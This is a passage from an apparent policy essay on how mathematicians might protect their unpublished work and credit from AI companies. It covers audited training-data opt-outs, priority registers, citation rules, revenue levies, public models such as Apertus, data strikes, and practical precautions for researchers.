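A company could record where its training data comes from and let an outsider inspect the records. OpenAI has accepted a similar arrangement for safety. Under *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November 2026, four organisations can evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols provide for a secure workplace, a way to settle disputes, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. An audit of training data could use much the same protocols, although these assessments don't cover whose work went into training.

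The auditor could check the records herself by opening test accounts, turning training off, typing in distinctive mathematics, and later searching the training data for it. If the opt-out failed for 1% of accounts, a test of 300 accounts would find no failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The test accounts would have to look like real ones, or the company could treat them with special care.

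A test like this shows whether the system works in general, but it can't rule out a failure in one person's case. A failure rate of 0.1% among 100 million accounts would still affect 100,000 of them. Someone in Thom's position needs a search for his own chats.

Keeping such records also reduces privacy, because someone has to preserve the link between a text and its owner that de-identification removes. A third party could hold the key to that link and use it only when an owner asks. Rewritten data is harder to trace, because the record ends if a model turns a chat into a practice problem and the program that stores the problem doesn't copy the label. The auditor would have to inspect those programs as well as the stored texts.

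### Waiting before competing

A company could promise not to work on a problem for, say, six months after a user shares a serious attempt at solving it. To keep that promise, the company would have to know which problems its users are working on, which means searching their private chats. Users could also abuse the rule by pasting in a list of 4,000 open problems, claiming progress on all of them, and renewing the claim twice a year.

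A register outside the company would avoid the searches. Researchers would deposit their drafts with, for example, a mathematical society, and the company would ask the society whether anyone was close to solving a problem before starting work on it. But a yes would itself be useful to the company, because a rumour was enough to draw OpenAI to the Millennium problems and the society's answer would be more reliable.

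The company should therefore ask only after it has a solution and before it announces it. It would first lodge its own proof with the register, so that neither side could copy from the other. If the register held a similar draft, both sides would publish on the same day. The company could still compete and would face only a short delay, and a researcher would not lose credit for a year's work because the company finished a few days earlier. The arrangement works only if rival companies join too.

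A longer wait is harder to justify because, as Juhász objects in Proofs and Prompts, keeping AI away from a problem can delay a public benefit.

### Giving credit

AGMAI asks companies to search the literature and cite the paper that introduced each idea, even if the model found the idea independently. The last condition is useful because it is often impossible to tell whether the model had seen the paper, and the company would have to cite it either way. Thom and Kun would get credit for their 2019 paper whatever happened to Thom's chats.

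Readers can check the result, and a company that runs 10,000 agents on one problem can afford a literature search. The company could still hide the important source in a list of 200 others. The rule doesn't cover an idea that exists only in a private chat, since there is no paper to cite. AGMAI also wants companies to document how they came to use AI on each problem they solve, which would at least show whether a rumour or a tip played a part.

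Universities can change how much credit counts in hiring without any company's agreement. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from academia, government and industry, who met in October. They want the profession to care less about being first, particularly when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. Hiring committees would instead value clear exposition, good questions and formalisation, as well as the expertise a mathematician gained from her own proof, even if an AI-generated proof overlaps with it.

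If committees did this, a mathematician who lost a race to a company would lose less. But a committee can easily adopt the wording and still hire whoever proved the theorem first. The Harvard group also suggests that departments might, for now, accept research statements that leave out future plans, so that applicants would not have to circulate their unfinished ideas to strangers.

### Sharing the money

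On 16 October, Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation. That is just under $7,000 for each of 722 manuscripts, less than Epoch AI offered for a single problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier. With a donation, the company also chooses how much to give and can stop giving. AGMAI had asked that existing nonprofits decide which efforts to support, rather than the companies or AGMAI itself.

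Sharing revenue with the people whose work went into training would be a bigger change. Paying for each chat is a bad idea, because people would soon have models write thousands of "expert corrections". A levy is more practical. Many European countries charge one on devices that can copy music or films, and collecting societies distribute the proceeds to rights holders without tracing who copied what.

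As a hypothetical example, if a company paid a levy of 0.5% on $20 billion in annual revenue into a fund shared equally by 100,000 researchers, each would get $1,000 a year. An equal split is simple to administer but underpays specialists. The levy also wouldn't help researchers who wanted to refuse to let companies train on their work, and a company might argue that paying it entitles it to train on everything.

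### Building public models

The Leiden group asks for public research laboratories independent of industry, and for public funding for computing. A model from such a laboratory would let a mathematician discuss a draft without handing it to a company that might be working on the same theorem. If the laboratory also published its training data, anyone could check what the model was trained on.

A Swiss project has shown that this is possible. In September 2025 the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion weights, together with its training recipe and the means to reconstruct its data. The developers honoured website owners' opt-outs, even for pages collected before the owners opted out.

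Apertus was never meant to match the best private models, and the gap in mathematics is wide. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem alone. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* suggests that keeping to its values may be worth a delay in results. A tenured professor can accept that delay more easily than a doctoral student competing for jobs. Public ownership doesn't guarantee consent, since a state laboratory, like a company, could train on researchers' work without asking.

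### Refusing to take part

A data strike is a coordinated refusal to supply the data that a company's models need. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated such strikes against recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, and concluded that the strikes can work. Vincent and Hecht (2021) then simulated users giving their data to a competitor instead. In some cases, contributions from 20% of users brought a small rival 80% of the way to the large company's best performance.

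A recommender system depends on its users for ratings, while a language model has already learned from an enormous stock of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how a model's prediction error depends on the amount of text, *D*:

*part of the error due to limited data ∝ 1 ÷ D^0.28*

Withdrawing 10% of the text raises that part of the error by about 3%, and withdrawing half raises it by about 21%. Mathematicians' writing is far less than 10% of the total, though it matters much more for mathematics than for anything else. A strike also can't remove what existing models have learned.

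Synthetic problems weaken a strike further, because a company with Lean and a model that can vary old problems could keep training a prover even if no mathematician published another proof.

Refusing to grade is more promising, because experts still judge some things better than software does, such as whether a proof takes an idea from someone else's paper. But thirteen judges were enough for the Open Proof Corpus, so a few well-paid specialists could undo a strike by hundreds of others. The exception is a small field where only a few people can judge the work, because if they all refused, the company would have nobody to hire.

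Mathematicians could also stop publishing open problems. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field", because anyone can now paste a problem into a model and wait an hour or two for an answer. Withholding the lists might slow companies, but students and outsiders also use them to find something to work on, and they would lose more than a company that already has thousands of problems.

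So far, refusal has worked mainly through publicity. The Caltech mathematicians withheld no data, yet OpenAI gave up its sponsorship within days. Companies use mathematics to advertise their models, and well-known mathematicians can undermine that advertising by objecting publicly. This gives them some influence over events, announcements and citations. Public objections are less likely to change how a company uses its training data, because outsiders can't see this and a concession would bring little good publicity.

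### What a researcher can do now

Most of these rules need a company's agreement, but a researcher can take some precautions without it.

- Use a university account for unpublished work, or turn training off before the first message. Someone who uses Codex with a personal account should check its separate setting too. This doesn't bind co-authors, and an opt-out may not cover old chats.
- Agree with co-authors at the start which tools and accounts everyone will use. The agreement is only as reliable as the least careful member of the group.
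- Avoid the feedback buttons in conversations that contain a draft. The model's maker then doesn't learn of the error, which is a small loss to other users.
- Run an open model on a local computer for the most sensitive ideas. Nothing has to leave the machine, but the model will be weaker than the best commercial ones, and a large one needs expensive hardware.
- Keep dated evidence by exporting chats and saving pictures of the account settings. A researcher can also publish a hash of a draft, which is a short code that a program computes from the file and that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash can later prove that she had the draft by that date, but not that a company used it.
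- Post a preprint as soon as the proof is sound. This secures priority and gives companies something to cite, but it also puts the text within reach of their crawlers, and a rushed paper may contain mistakes.
- Before writing problems or grading answers for money, ask who the customer is, who will own the material, and whether anyone may train on it. Since Epoch AI now promises its contributors openness about sponsors and data access, people can ask other organisations for the same. A verbal assurance is hard to enforce, so the answers should be in the contract.
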